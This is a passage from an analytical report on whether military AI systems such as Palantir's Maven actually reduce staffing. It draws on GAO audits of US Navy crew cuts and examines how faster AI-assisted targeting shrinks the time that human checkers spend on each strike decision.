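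Karp's clearest promise about headcount concerned his own company. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 he said he wanted ten times the revenue with 3,600 people, down from 4,100. This claim has a baseline, and outsiders can check it. A year later the finance chief, Dave Glazer, named technical hiring as one of the main reasons for rising costs. This suggests that a firm selling automation can save on some staff and spend the money on others. It does not prove that Karp missed his target, because a company can hire engineers while other staff leave.

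### How far Palantir would automate a strike

Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, said in May 2026 that a human stays in the loop, but the system can adapt "to the extent that it [the military] wants to automate targeting", within the law. *Special Report* (Rozouvan, 2026), an article for the defence publisher Janes, describes how that might work. After a person approves a target, the software connects the sensor to the weapon. In one example from a Palantir representative, it sends a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile.

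This removes the people who would otherwise pass the order along. Some of them do little more than copy coordinates from one screen to another, and a machine may well make fewer copying errors. But each person can also ask why the target is next to a farmhouse. Scully leaves that trade-off to the customer, which is reasonable for a supplier, since a government should decide how its own forces use weapons. This also lets Palantir sell to a force whether it keeps all of its checkers or none.

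### Shield AI and Helsing

In May 2026 the Pentagon selected Shield AI's software, Hivemind, for LUCAS, a programme of cheap drones that destroy themselves when they attack. Shield AI (2026) announced that one operator would command a swarm of the drones in a demonstration that autumn. The company promised a shorter time from detection to action and large numbers of low-cost weapons working together, but did not mention wages.

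The announcement compares Hivemind with "traditional autopilots" that cannot leave a planned route. It does not give the number of people the Pentagon would otherwise need to control the same swarm, so readers cannot calculate a staff saving from it. It states that the drones "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention", but also that humans "remain in control of strike decisions". Both could be true if a person chooses the target and the drones decide how to reach it. Even then, somebody would have to specify what a swarm that adapts on the way should do if the target moves or a civilian bus stops beside it.

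Shield AI also promotes its products as a way to keep people safe. Its page about Hivemind quotes Yamam, Israel's police counter-terrorism unit, as saying that it "saved many lives in combat". This probably refers to drones entering buildings ahead of people, a use intended to keep people out of danger. But a customer's quotation doesn't establish how many lives were saved, just as citing a single operator doesn't establish how much was saved on salaries.

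In March 2025, Helsing's Henry Gates urged Britain to develop military AI quickly, but he made no claim about staff numbers and was not calling for officers to approve strikes faster. He argued that AI might deter conventional war as nuclear weapons deter nuclear war. Asked about human control, he listed how much the military delegates, whether anyone monitors the model for drift, and whether people fully control its development, according to Computer Weekly. Drift means a system's performance moves away from what its makers intended. Monitoring for it takes staff, so the kind of control Gates described could increase staff costs.

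### Comparing the claims

| Claim | Work the software takes over | Compared with | Measured by an outsider? | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril, Lattice for Mission Autonomy, 2023 | Flying and coordinating drones, some oversight | Existing drone crews, no number | No figure given | Lower cost per drone, or more drones |
| Anduril, IBCS-M, 2025 | Part of air-defence fire control | No number | No figure given | More threats per operator |
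| Palantir, Maven, 2024 | Preparing strikes | 2,000 staff in 2003 | Georgetown study reported it | Same output with fewer people |
| Palantir, intelligence sharing, 2024 | Part of a disclosure review | Three days | No figure given | Faster decisions |
| Palantir, sensor to weapon, 2026 | Passing on an approved strike | No number | Janes saw a demonstration | Faster strikes |
| Shield AI, Hivemind for LUCAS, 2026 | Navigation and coordination | Older autopilots | Demonstration planned | More drones per operator |

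Only one of these claims starts from a headcount. None of the suppliers proposes to remove human approval entirely, and all of them mainly offer to automate the work before or after it. The press paraphrase of Schimpf comes closest to openly promising fewer checkers. It is unsurprising that none goes further, since having fewer people to catch mistakes would be a poor selling point. A buyer could still cut checkers after installing any of these products.

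In 2023 and 2024, Anduril and Palantir both argued that spending less on people would free money for fighting power. In 2025 and 2026 they, like Shield AI, emphasised speed, military advantage, safety and the number of machines per operator. The argument that personnel are scarce comes mainly from Anduril. The shift away from money could simply reflect which speeches and announcements reporters covered. It could also be because the American defence budget is growing, and a customer with more to spend may care less about saving.

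Anduril, Palantir, Shield AI and Helsing all make their money from AI software or machines that depend on it. An established arms maker that sells crewed ships and aircraft may be less eager to tell customers they have too many crew.

### Selling software that keeps people

Some suppliers argue that people should stay central. Al Bowman, whose company sells AI that advises people, warned about cutting them out to save money. Sankar made a similar argument about factories on the second-quarter call. He described a man who makes submarine parts and still "turns wrenches for a living". The man built an AI application that cut production planning from 30 or 40 days to less than one. Sankar said AI alone could not have done it, because it needed what workers had learned on the production line. He called the models commodities, "but the American worker is not", according to StatementDog's transcript.

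He may be right, but Palantir sells the platform on which the worker built the application. A worker can be essential to designing a tool that later leaves less work for the colleagues who used to do the planning. Keeping a person at the point of approval may also suit suppliers because, if a strike goes wrong, they can say that their software only made a recommendation and the customer's officer approved it. No executive quoted here has given this reason, but it would be sensible for a company's lawyers to want that protection.

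### Dear's duty to delegate and Schwarz's objections

Keith Dear of Fujitsu went further than any of these companies in March 2025, arguing that militaries have a duty to hand decisions to machines that outperform soldiers. He said the law of armed conflict already supplies the tests. An attacker must positively identify the target, and the attack must be necessary, proportionate, humane and lawful. Militaries apply these tests to soldiers, so they could apply them to a machine. Dear was confident that machines would soon reach that standard. People might stay "before the loop", presumably setting limits in advance, but they would no longer be in it.

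Target identification has a right answer that somebody can check later. Proportionality is harder to test because it requires weighing expected civilian harm against military gain, and two competent lawyers may disagree about the same strike. Testers could score a machine on how often it agrees with the lawyers, but a high score would not show that its judgment was better than theirs.

It also matters which errors are counted. Dear spoke of machines having a "lower false negative" rate, which in target identification normally means missing fewer real targets. Suppose there are 50 rocket launchers and 50 grain lorries. Soldiers strike 40 launchers and two lorries, while a machine strikes 48 launchers and eight lorries. The machine misses two launchers instead of ten, but it hits four times as many lorries. Dear may have meant mistakes in general, but a contract based on the literal meaning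 of his words would favour a machine that shoots more.

Elke Schwarz disagreed with him on practical and moral grounds, though most of her objections appear before his argument in Computer Weekly and are not a direct reply to it. She doubted the technology and its data, and she saw a contradiction in promising human control at every point over systems meant to reduce the human's role. Giving the officer a better screen does not resolve this contradiction if the buyer wanted the system because officers are slow.

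Schwarz's practical doubts could fade as AI improves, which it has done quickly since she spoke, but her moral objection would remain. She said an AI system necessarily sees people as objects, made of "edges and traces", and that relying on it would shape how its users see other people. A defender of Dear could answer that a bomber crew at 30,000 feet sees even less of the people below, and that a machine never shoots out of anger. But that compares the machine with a bad human decision, while Schwarz was asking who takes the ethical decision once the human has gone.

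A machine that makes better decisions than a soldier might still do worse than the two working together. Dear's case for leaving the soldier out therefore holds only if the soldier adds nothing or takes too long. His test would still be stricter than anything in the suppliers' marketing, because an armed force would first have to measure how often its own people get these decisions wrong.

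## What audits found when militaries cut staff

For much of the 2000s, the US Navy tried to save money by sailing its warships with fewer people and using technology to do some of their work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, has followed the results for more than twenty years. These ships had nothing like modern AI, and most of the sailors removed from them had been repairing pumps or standing watch, not choosing targets. But the Navy had to estimate how much work the technology would remove and who would do the rest, as a buyer of AI also must.

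### A third of the cost of a ship

People are the largest cost of owning a warship, according to GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003). Buying a ship accounts for about 30% of its lifetime cost, and running it accounts for about 65%. About half of the running costs, or roughly a third of the total, go on people. In 2003 the Navy was planning to buy 7.4 ships a year, enough to support a fleet of about 259, but it wanted a fleet of 375. Members of Congress hoped that smaller crews would help pay for new ships.

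The boldest plan was for a new destroyer, the DD(X), with a crew 60% to 70% smaller than on the previous class. GAO estimated that this could save $18 billion over the lives of 32 ships. The auditors supported the plan and criticised the Navy for not setting similar targets for other new ships. They wanted engineers to decide early in each design which tasks to give to people and which to machines. But they also recognised that tight budgets encouraged the Navy to put old equipment into new ships, because labour-saving equipment costs money to develop years before it saves wages. The Navy eventually built only three of the destroyers, so most of the estimated $18 billion in savings could not be achieved.

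### Optimal manning

In October 2001 the US Navy began testing smaller crews on two ships already in service, the cruiser USS Mobile Bay and the destroyer USS Milius, under a programme called *optimal manning*. Analysts studied individual jobs, and the Navy merged several watch stations so that one sailor did the work of several. In normal conditions at sea, it also removed the port and starboard lookouts, who watch the water on either side of the ship. In March 2004 it extended the changes to its other cruisers and destroyers.

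GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010) compares the crews before and after. The figures are averages per ship and leave out officers, whose numbers hardly changed.

| Enlisted sailors | Cruiser, 2001 | Cruiser, 2009 | Destroyer, 2001 | Destroyer, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed, by the Navy's calculation | 383 | 301 | 324 | 259 |
| Posts funded | 345 | 295 | 292 | 251 |
| Assigned to the ship | 342 | 291 | 290 | 240 |

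The Navy reduced the number of sailors it said a ship needed by about 20%. The number assigned fell by less, 15% on cruisers and 17% on destroyers, because the ships had never had as many people as the Navy said they needed. In 2001 the average cruiser had 89% of its required sailors. In 2009 it had 97%, even though it had 51 fewer sailors. An official who looked only at the percentage would have thought the shortage was nearly over. A targeting cell could improve its staffing figures in the same way if somebody lowered the number of checkers the work is supposed to require.

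### The hours in the formula

Some of the reduction came from the trials and some came from arithmetic. In simplified form, the Navy calculates a crew like this:

sailors needed = hours of work × (1 + allowance) ÷ hours each sailor can work

The Navy's general productivity allowance adds time for the delays that come with any job. In February 2002 the Navy cut it from 20% to between 2% and 8%. It also halved a separate allowance for getting tools out and putting them away, from 30% to 15%, and raised the standard working week at sea from 67 hours to 70.

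If the allowance for tools is left out, a ship with 10,000 hours of work a week needs about 179 sailors under the old figures (10,000 × 1.2 ÷ 67). With an allowance of 5% and a 70-hour week, it needs 150, which is 29 fewer sailors for the same amount of work.

An article for the U.S. Naval Institute attributes maintenance overruns and exhausted crews to the longer workweek. But going from 67 hours to 70 reduces the crew by only about 4%, which can't explain most of the cut. In the example, the smaller allowance accounts for more of the cut than the longer week does.

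GAO found no evidence that the Navy had done the analysis its own rules required before changing these numbers. Navy officials said they had changed them to bring the stated requirement down to the number of posts already funded. They also cited a 2001 study as evidence that sailors could work a longer week, but that study covered a single ship and warned against using it to lengthen the week on others. The Navy's internal auditors complained in 2005 that the changes had no verifiable basis. The Navy replied that it had asked for money for a proper study, but GAO found no sign of one as of April 2010.

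Cruisers and destroyers had always sailed with fewer people than the formula required, so the officials argued that its figures might be too high. However, the ships were also getting by because their crews worked longer than the formula assumed and people ashore did some of the maintenance.

The Navy counted only work at sea, because it had long assumed that ships were busier there than in port. Sailors told GAO that work in port was growing. After the terrorist attacks in that period, they had to stand more armed guard duty and train for it. The Navy had also shrunk the repair shops on shore, so crews had to do some of the shops' work. Fewer sailors were on board to do it, because people take leave and attend courses when a ship is in port. One office had cut its staff on the assumption that another would absorb the work, while the second office was cutting its own staff on the same assumption.

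### Ninety hours a week

GAO's *The Size and Composition of Navy Ship Crews* (2017) reports that an internal Navy study in 2014 found sailors at sea were working about 90 hours a week instead of 70. Including training and administrative duties, they were on duty for 108 hours, compared with the 81 allotted. At 90 hours each, 240 sailors do as much work as 309 sailors working 70. Sailors earn no overtime, so the extra labour cost the Navy nothing in wages, but sailors lost rest and free time. GAO's *Right-Sizing Navy Ship Crews* (2017) describes this loss as a hazard to safety and morale.

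Richard Spencer, then the Navy Secretary, disputed the study because sailors had reported their own hours and, he believed, had counted meals as work (*SecNav Questions Reports of 100-Hour Work Weeks for Sailors*, 2017). People do overestimate how long they work, but meals would have to take nearly four hours a day to explain the difference between 108 and 81 hours a week.

Navy Times (2017) reported that the Navy had restored some posts after optimal manning ended but kept the 70-hour week. In November 2018 the Navy's analysts finished reassessing how sailors across the fleet spend all 168 hours of the week, and in January 2019 the Navy changed its rules. It also began to count work in port. The new figures showed that its main class of destroyer, the DDG 51, needed 32 more people, an increase of about 10%, and that a class of amphibious transport ship needed 23 more. These details come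 from the follow-up notes to GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017).

It took about seventeen years to correct three numbers in a formula, even though anyone could have counted the hours on the ships. A military that brings in AI will similarly have to estimate how long a person needs to check one recommendation. If it takes the figure from a supplier's demonstration, or bases it on the number of posts it can afford, it may not find out for some time that the figure is wrong.

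### Whether the ships got worse

Sailors on the 11 ships that GAO visited for its 2010 report thought the staff cuts were harming the ships and could lead to more accidents. Navy inspectors judged one of the 59 cruisers and destroyers they examined from 2003 to 2007 unfit for sustained combat, then three of 17 in 2008 and three of nine in 2009. GAO considered these numbers too small to show a trend, and found no trend in serious accidents either.

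Before the cuts, a crew usually prepared its ship for inspection alone. By 2010 crews were too small to do this, and sailors from other ships and from shore came aboard to help with the repairs and painting. A ship could therefore pass because of helpers who left after the inspection.

With smaller crews, resupply at sea also took longer. Destroyer crews told GAO that they used to run two stations at once when taking on supplies from another ship, but now had enough people for only one. The two ships have to steam dangerously close together during the transfer, so a slower transfer prolonged the danger. This would not appear in accident figures unless the ships collided.

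CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, found that reports of failed equipment rose as crews on cruisers, destroyers and frigates shrank, and that the two were highly correlated. Performance in air-defence exercises also declined. But inspections showed no clear trend, and the Navy's own readiness ratings did not fall. The Navy was changing training and maintenance in the same years, so the correlation can't show how much of the rise in failures came from smaller crews.

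In 2017, the year of two fatal collisions involving Navy destroyers, GAO warned that the crew cuts might be creating safety risks.

### What happened to the savings

By 2010 the Navy had concluded that optimal manning had harmed the readiness of its ships, and it began to restore the crews. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* later examined the costs, using data from 2000 to 2015. It found that personnel spending had fallen for most ship classes, even after the Navy put some sailors back, but that higher maintenance costs had offset the reductions. The total cost of operating and supporting the ships and the backlog of repairs both rose during the main optimal manning period, which GAO dates from 2003 to 2012.

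John Pendleton, the GAO director who led the work, said on the agency's podcast that the Navy cut crews to save money, but "it just didn't work out that way", and the ships deteriorated. In the report, however, Navy officials blamed the higher maintenance costs on longer deployments and other factors as well as smaller crews, and GAO did not isolate the effect of smaller crews.

Costs and backlogs kept rising for most ship classes after the programme ended. This suggests that something other than small crews was the main cause, since the figures might otherwise have improved once sailors returned. But neglected maintenance can take years to become expensive. If a sailor has no time to replace a seal in 2005, the pump may not fail until 2012. GAO's figures are consistent with either explanation, or with a mix of the two.

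The Navy expected smaller crews to lower costs, but total costs rose even though it spent less on pay. The audit is good evidence against counting a lower pay bill as a saving. It is weaker evidence about how much each missing sailor cost, because these data can't rule out that costs would have risen even faster with full crews.

The Navy restored posts on paper without having enough sailors to fill them. According to GAO, surface ships had 8% fewer enlisted sailors than they required in October 2016 and 15% fewer in September 2020. By November 2023 the fleet needed 84,379 enlisted sailors and had 70,705 aboard, Stars and Stripes (2024) reported. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) includes a survey of executive officers that drew answers from 91% of 232 ships. Of those who answered, 63% said that the number of sailors assigned to their ships made repairs at sea moderately to extremely difficult.

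The Navy cut posts to save money and later had posts it could not fill. Part of this shortage had always been there, but optimal manning had hidden it by lowering the number of sailors that ships were said to need. Someone who looked at the ships only in 2023 would see a shortage of people and a good reason to buy machines.

### A ship designed for a small crew

Designing a new ship to need fewer sailors is easier than removing them from an old one, so the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship for coastal waters, was a fairer test of smaller crews. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014) explains that the Navy chose a minimal crew to lower the ship's operating costs. An earlier audit, GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2010), puts the crew at 78, with 40 to run the ship, 23 to look after its aircraft, and usually 15 to operate the equipment for a particular mission, such as hunting mines.

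According to MarineLink's *Fatigue Afflicts US Navy LCS Crews*, automation was supposed to reduce the crew's work on USS Freedom, the first Littoral Combat Ship, but some of it did not perform as expected, and crews were soon tired. The Navy added 20 bunks. It fixed some of the faults on later ships, so the trouble was partly that Freedom was a first version. But the Navy had set the crew size before it knew whether the automation would work, and sailors had to do the work that the automation did not.

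In 2016, after engine failures on two ships, the Navy reviewed the whole programme. According to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022), it merged the core crew, which had grown to 50, with the mission crew to make a single crew of 70. Leaving out the aircraft staff, that was about a quarter more than the 55 in the original plan. Three crews used to share two ships, but the Navy now gives each ship two crews. If everyone except the aircraft staff rotated in this way, the number of sailors the Navy had to pay for each ship grew by about 70%, from about 83 to 140.

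With so few sailors on board, the Navy relied on contractors for much of the maintenance. It also intended this to cut costs, but it had to pay for American contractors to travel overseas whenever a ship needed work there, according to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2021). The Navy then decided to give some of the maintenance back to its own people, but this proved difficult. It had not settled which tasks they would do, how many teams it needed, or how to obtain the technical data for the repairs. A force that hands its checking to a software supplier could have the same difficulty taking it back.

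In 2011 the Navy estimated that operating and supporting 35 of these ships for 25 years would cost $38 billion. By the end of 2018 the estimate was over $60 billion, after adjusting for inflation. The yearly cost per ship rose from about $43 million to at least $69 million. Crew size is only one cause, as the ships also had unreliable engines and equipment. GAO noted that the first estimates had not allowed for the risks of an untried way of running ships, and that later ones were approaching the cost of larger ships with larger crews.

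The Navy adopted small crews to save money but did not keep the accounts needed to show whether it had. For the mission equipment, it reported only maintenance costs, averaged per ship across the fleet, so no one could tell what any one type of equipment cost to maintain. It also had not worked out what moving maintenance from contractors to sailors would cost.

### The people behind a drone

Drones carry no crew, but they still need a lot of people. The Air Force estimated that keeping one Predator on patrol around the clock took about 168 people, working in several shifts, and it gave a higher figure for the larger Reaper.

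By 2012 the Air Force had declared that finding people for its unmanned aircraft was its most critical staffing problem. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, explains why. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted drones urgently, so the military sent prototypes to war before it had finished testing them. The designers had wanted to show that an aircraft could fly by remote control, and had given little thought to which tasks a computer might do. Troops then found new uses for the drones, such as following the people who planted roadside bombs. The software worked poorly for uses its designers had not planned for, and the military usually responded by adding staff.

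The board proposed three ways to need fewer people:

- Computers could take over take-off, landing and navigation, so that one operator could manage several aircraft. People would still supervise and make critical decisions such as releasing a weapon.
- Sensors on the aircraft could monitor its condition and warn of faults, which should make it more reliable and reduce the maintenance staff.
- Software could help the analysts who turn video and other sensor data into intelligence. They made up about a third of the people who supported Air Force drones.

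If that one-third share applies to the Predator, about 56 of its 168 people were analysts. The board wanted to increase how much they could do, rather than remove them, because the amount of data was growing so fast that they were struggling to keep up. Having one operator fly several aircraft adds to the data, so the first proposal makes the third proposal more urgent.

The board was concerned about costs, since it expected budgets to shrink after the wars and called manpower a large part of them. The Pentagon's 2013 roadmap for unmanned systems also listed manpower among its main cost drivers. But the board wanted "to free people for more critical purposes", which would ease the Air Force's shortage without reducing its pay bill.

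The board also warned against trying to replace a person with a machine without considering how the machine changes everyone else's work and training, a mistake it called the "Substitution Myth". For example, the board thought that the military would need more testers with skills in robotics and AI, because a system that makes its own choices cannot be tested with a fixed script. These testers would be scarce and probably expensive, and their pay would appear in a different budget from the drone crews' pay.

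Software ownership also affects the savings. The government had not bought the rights to the code for many of its drones, so only the original developer could upgrade it. The board wanted the military to buy the software separately from the aircraft and own it, so that other firms could compete to improve it and keep upgrade prices down. These proposals are evidence of where people worked and where the board saw waste, but not of actual savings.

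### Classrooms and offices

The Navy also tried to save money by replacing teachers with computer-based lessons, which is closer to what AI firms now offer offices. Until 2003, new officers spent six months in Rhode Island learning navigation, engineering and ship handling from instructors, and practised on simulators and small boats. The Navy replaced the course with six computer discs to work through after joining their ships, followed by three weeks at the school. Officials estimated this saved about $50 million a year. A similar change for enlisted engineers cut their average course from 101 days to 71.

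This appears to be one of the clearest savings in any of these audits. There was also some evidence that the teaching had improved. When the Navy tested two groups of engineering students, those on the new course remembered more. But it tested them only once, just after the training, and did not find out what they could do once they reached a ship.

Officers and senior sailors on the 11 ships that GAO visited thought the new arrivals knew less. One officer compared learning from the discs to learning to repair a car by searching the internet. Many senior sailors said they now had to supervise juniors closely, or do jobs themselves that juniors used to do alone. The Navy was also shrinking the crews, which left fewer people to teach the new arrivals. The Navy had no measurements to contradict these opinions, though older sailors often think that the young are badly trained. Nobody had counted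 the hours that senior sailors spent teaching on board, although the Navy had counted the days and dollars it saved in the classroom.

The problem persisted in 2023, when GAO surveyed the fleet for *Navy Readiness*. Three-quarters of the executive officers who answered said that repairs were moderately to extremely difficult for sailors relying on the available formal training. Navy officials told GAO that over thirty years the service had tried to reduce costs by closing repair facilities, shrinking crews, cutting practical training and giving more repairs to contractors. Each of these measures is easier to justify if the others are not taken, because a small crew can manage if it is well trained, and a badly trained crew can manage if there is a repair shop on the pier.

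Claims about the latest office software need the same care. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and stores supplies for the American forces, now has nearly 200 software agents, and the department gives its staff access to chatbots through a service called GenAI.mil. A count of agents measures how much software an office is running, but not how many hours of work the software does or how many hours people spend correcting it.

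Automated procurement is claimed to save the Army $37 million a year. At $150,000 a post, the rate used in the earlier example of the reviewers, that would pay for about 247 people. If the Army abolished 247 posts, it saved the money. If the software instead freed about 440,000 hours of those people's time, and they spent it clearing a backlog of contracts, the $37 million is the value of that time and the pay bill has not changed. An auditor would have to compare staffing tables to find out which happened.

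A fall in staff numbers would not by itself show that AI had replaced people. The Pentagon cut its civilian workforce in 2025 while it was bringing in AI tools, but the timing does not establish that one caused the other. An organisation can cut posts to meet a target and then look for software to cope with the result. Some of the work may also stop, or pass to soldiers paid from a different budget. Attributing a lost post to AI would require an official record of the tasks that went with the post and the system that now does them.

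### Work that leaves no backlog

In each of these cases, the cuts quickly saved money in one place but moved at least some of the work elsewhere. Sailors and contractors did the maintenance that smaller crews had left undone, some of it years later. Analysts watched what the drones recorded, and senior sailors finished training junior ones. The people who made the cuts compared the pay bill before and after, but the cuts also led to new expenses for repair yards, more work for other units or less sleep for staff.

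The Navy discovered the effects of its staff cuts because ships that nobody maintains eventually break down, and someone has to report the fault and order a part. Similar problems in targeting are less likely to be noticed and corrected. If a cell loses three of its four checkers, the remaining one can keep up by spending less time on each target, so no backlog reveals the problem. A missed check on a farmhouse comes to light only if someone later investigates who was inside.

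## Targeting staffs that use Maven and similar systems

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented case of AI doing part of a targeting staff's work. Most of the public information about it comes from people who built it, use it or were allowed to watch it being used, and the best-known claim about its effect on staffing goes back to one sentence in one study.

### How Maven handles a target

A staff using Maven to find the rocket launcher beside the farmhouse starts with data. The version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024 and draws on more now, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The sources include drone video, radar images and intercepted signals. In an example from Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site summarising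 a report in The Economist, an Iranian mentions on Telegram that a missile launcher has passed the house, and Maven matches the post with satellite data on emissions from military radios.

Computer-vision models, programs that recognise objects in pictures, search the images. When one of them detects a possible launcher, a yellow box appears round it on the user's screen. Friendly forces, schools and hospitals appear in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of reporting by Bloomberg. An analyst then accepts or rejects the label. Probasco found that soldiers also switched a model off when they noticed it becoming less accurate.

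If the analyst accepts the launcher, it joins a list of possible targets. CENTCOM's intelligence staff keep thousands of these in a database, along with lists of places that nobody may strike. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), a "weaponeer" then matches each target with a munition, a lawyer tells the commander what the strike would do, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders for each unit. Maven helps with the matching by ranking the available aircraft and launchers by distance, fuel and time to strike. It then sends the request up the chain of command for approval and the order down to the unit. After the strike, it displays new images so that analysts can judge the damage.

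The first AI-located target that American soldiers struck was a decommissioned tank on a training ground. OODA Loop, quoting Bloomberg, reports that people confirmed the program had picked out the right object, and the system then sent a rocket launcher the instruction to fire.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staffs used to do all this in eight or nine systems, moving detections from one to another by hand. That copying could be dangerous. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that a planner working from an old copy of the no-strike list may send aircraft to a place added to it since. A single shared list makes that error less likely, however small the staff.

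### Where the language models came in

Maven was fusing data and assessing damage before it had a language model. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude onto classified networks. The Pentagon has since told its suppliers to remove Claude. Language models let an officer type a question about the battlefield instead of searching several menus. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that they can also take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. Another tool helps staff look up the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

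In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the language models speed up the work that leads to a decision but do not find targets in images. Defense One similarly describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates other parts of Maven and does not directly recommend targets. That distinction is less clear if a language model also proposes courses of action, as one did in a demonstration Palantir published in 2023. An officer who asks for three ways to stop an armoured column may never consider a fourth option, such as waiting.

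### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco puts the 18th Airborne Corps at roughly 20 people "in its targeting cell", whereas the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

The wording suggests that the two numbers may cover different groups. Twenty people worked in the modern cell, while the 2,000 may include everyone who supplied the old one with intelligence. The modern cell also depends on people outside the room, because other units and agencies produce its data feeds. Engineers from the suppliers sat beside the soldiers in exercises, and a separate company tested the software continuously. The study does not break down the 2,000, but if, hypothetically, 60 of them worked in the 2003 cell and the rest supported it from elsewhere, the fair comparison would be 20 with 60.

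The settings differed too. The corps was taking part in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that start with simulations and end with live rounds fired at practice targets, with no civilians living nearby. The staff in 2003 were fighting a war against people who hid and moved among civilians.

The study does not define the performance that the corps matched. It gives no number of targets, time per target or error rate for either cell, and cites no source for the comparison. The corps shared Maven data with the researchers under an agreement, so the claim may rest on good evidence that outsiders cannot inspect. Probasco explains that it would not be appropriate to publish details of a system still in use, and she was studying how the Army developed Maven rather than running a trial of it.

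The claim became firmer as other people repeated it:

- Palantir's executives quoted it to investors in November 2024.
- In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who ran the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said that the corps had used Maven to "match and even exceed" the 2003 cell, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). The article gives 2,000 as the number of people in the old cell itself.
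- The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American campaign group, lists "20 soldiers instead of 2,000" among Maven's features.
- CSIS quotes the original wording and calls it the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity.
- In July 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that 20 people had done work that "had required" 2,000. They date this to 2022, whereas CSIS dates the exercises to 2023 and 2024.

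None of them adds a new measurement. The only different figure comes from Joe O'Callaghan, the now retired colonel who led the corps's work on Maven. According to Hvylya, he said on a podcast that a staff could use it to plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the people, which would be 200 instead of 2,000. He added that the system had improved since. He may have been talking about planning a whole campaign, in which case both figures could be right.

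A large gain is still plausible. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the programme, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, 60 people could do the analysis that once took 2,000. To get from 60 to 20, they would each have to analyse three times as fast or leave some of the analysis out. Cukor's percentages sound like a guess made in conversation, but they show how a staff could shrink a long way before anybody had to check less, and they suggest that the cut from 60 people to 20 is the one to worry about.

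### Seconds per decision

Army leaders hope that units using Maven will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. A 20-person cell has 72,000 seconds of staff time in an hour, or 72 seconds per decision. That has to cover everything the cell does, from confirming the object to choosing the weapon. If four of the 20 check targets, each target gets about 14 seconds of checking. If one officer has to approve every target, each gets 3.6 seconds.

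This is a goal, and a real headquarters may never work this way. Dismissals also take less time than approvals. An officer who spends two seconds rejecting each of 900 obvious lorries has half of the hour left for the other 100 targets, or 18 seconds for each. Ten officers sharing the work would have 342 seconds per target. In 18 seconds, an officer can read a summary and look at a picture but cannot ring somebody to ask who lives in the farmhouse, so the officer has to trust that another person has already checked.

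Manson reported a less extreme figure for one person in Bloomberg Businessweek in February 2024. With Maven, a targeting officer could sign off as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, the average time per target falls from 120 seconds to 45. The rates alone do not show how the officer previously spent the other 75 seconds. If the officer spent them opening files in other systems, each target may still be getting as careful a look as before, but if the officer spent them looking at the picture, the check has become weaker.

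Maven does not determine how staffs use the time it saves. If the commander still needs only 30 targets an hour, the officer could finish in 22.5 minutes, or keep spending two minutes on each target and use the saved time to examine it more carefully. The officer has to cut the time to 45 seconds per target only if the commander wants 80 targets an hour.

Other claims about speed cover the whole process. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported from an early Scarlet Dragon exercise that AI had shortened a decision from up to five hours to one and improved accuracy. Whitworth said in 2025 that one cell had gone from hours to minutes. Like Palantir's figure for sharing intelligence with allies, these are elapsed times, so they are weak evidence of how long anybody examined the target.

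### How often it is right

In tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps's analysts. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* adds that Maven did worse outside deserts, which made up much of its training data. Manson says in her interview with Bateman that the models were not ready for snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that American staff asked technology companies to retrain them overnight. The models seem to have improved, since Maven found more than 260 potential targets for Ukraine on one day that year, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book about the programme.

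The test results are old, and the 60% accuracy figure could now be 80% or 99%. The corps and its suppliers worked in 90-day cycles of development and testing, so the software has probably changed many times since. CSIS says Maven has by all accounts improved dramatically, but gives no newer accuracy figure. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in the war with Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

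The old percentages can still show why it matters how a force combines its people with its software. If a large set of images contains 100 launchers, the software finds 60 of them and analysts searching alone find 84. If both search every image and their mistakes are unrelated, together they find about 94. But if the force saves labour by showing analysts only the images the software has flagged, they can find at most 60, and they find about 50 if they recognise 84% of those. The figure of 94 is too optimistic, because a well-hidden launcher is hard for both to spot. Even so, the same people and software could do better or worse than the analysts alone, depending on which images the analysts are allowed to see.

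Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that having people review only the doubtful cases is unreliable, because image classifiers can report high confidence in a wrong answer. The percentages also don't measure how often the software or the analysts mistook a grain lorry for a launcher, which is the kind of error that endangers civilians.

According to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), Cukor pushed the military to use barely tested systems in real wars instead of waiting for reliable software. He believed that only use in the field would improve the systems and teach soldiers when to trust them. Some of his own team objected. His approach depends on people finding and reporting the software's mistakes, so it needs more checkers at the start than a finished product would.

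### The war with Iran

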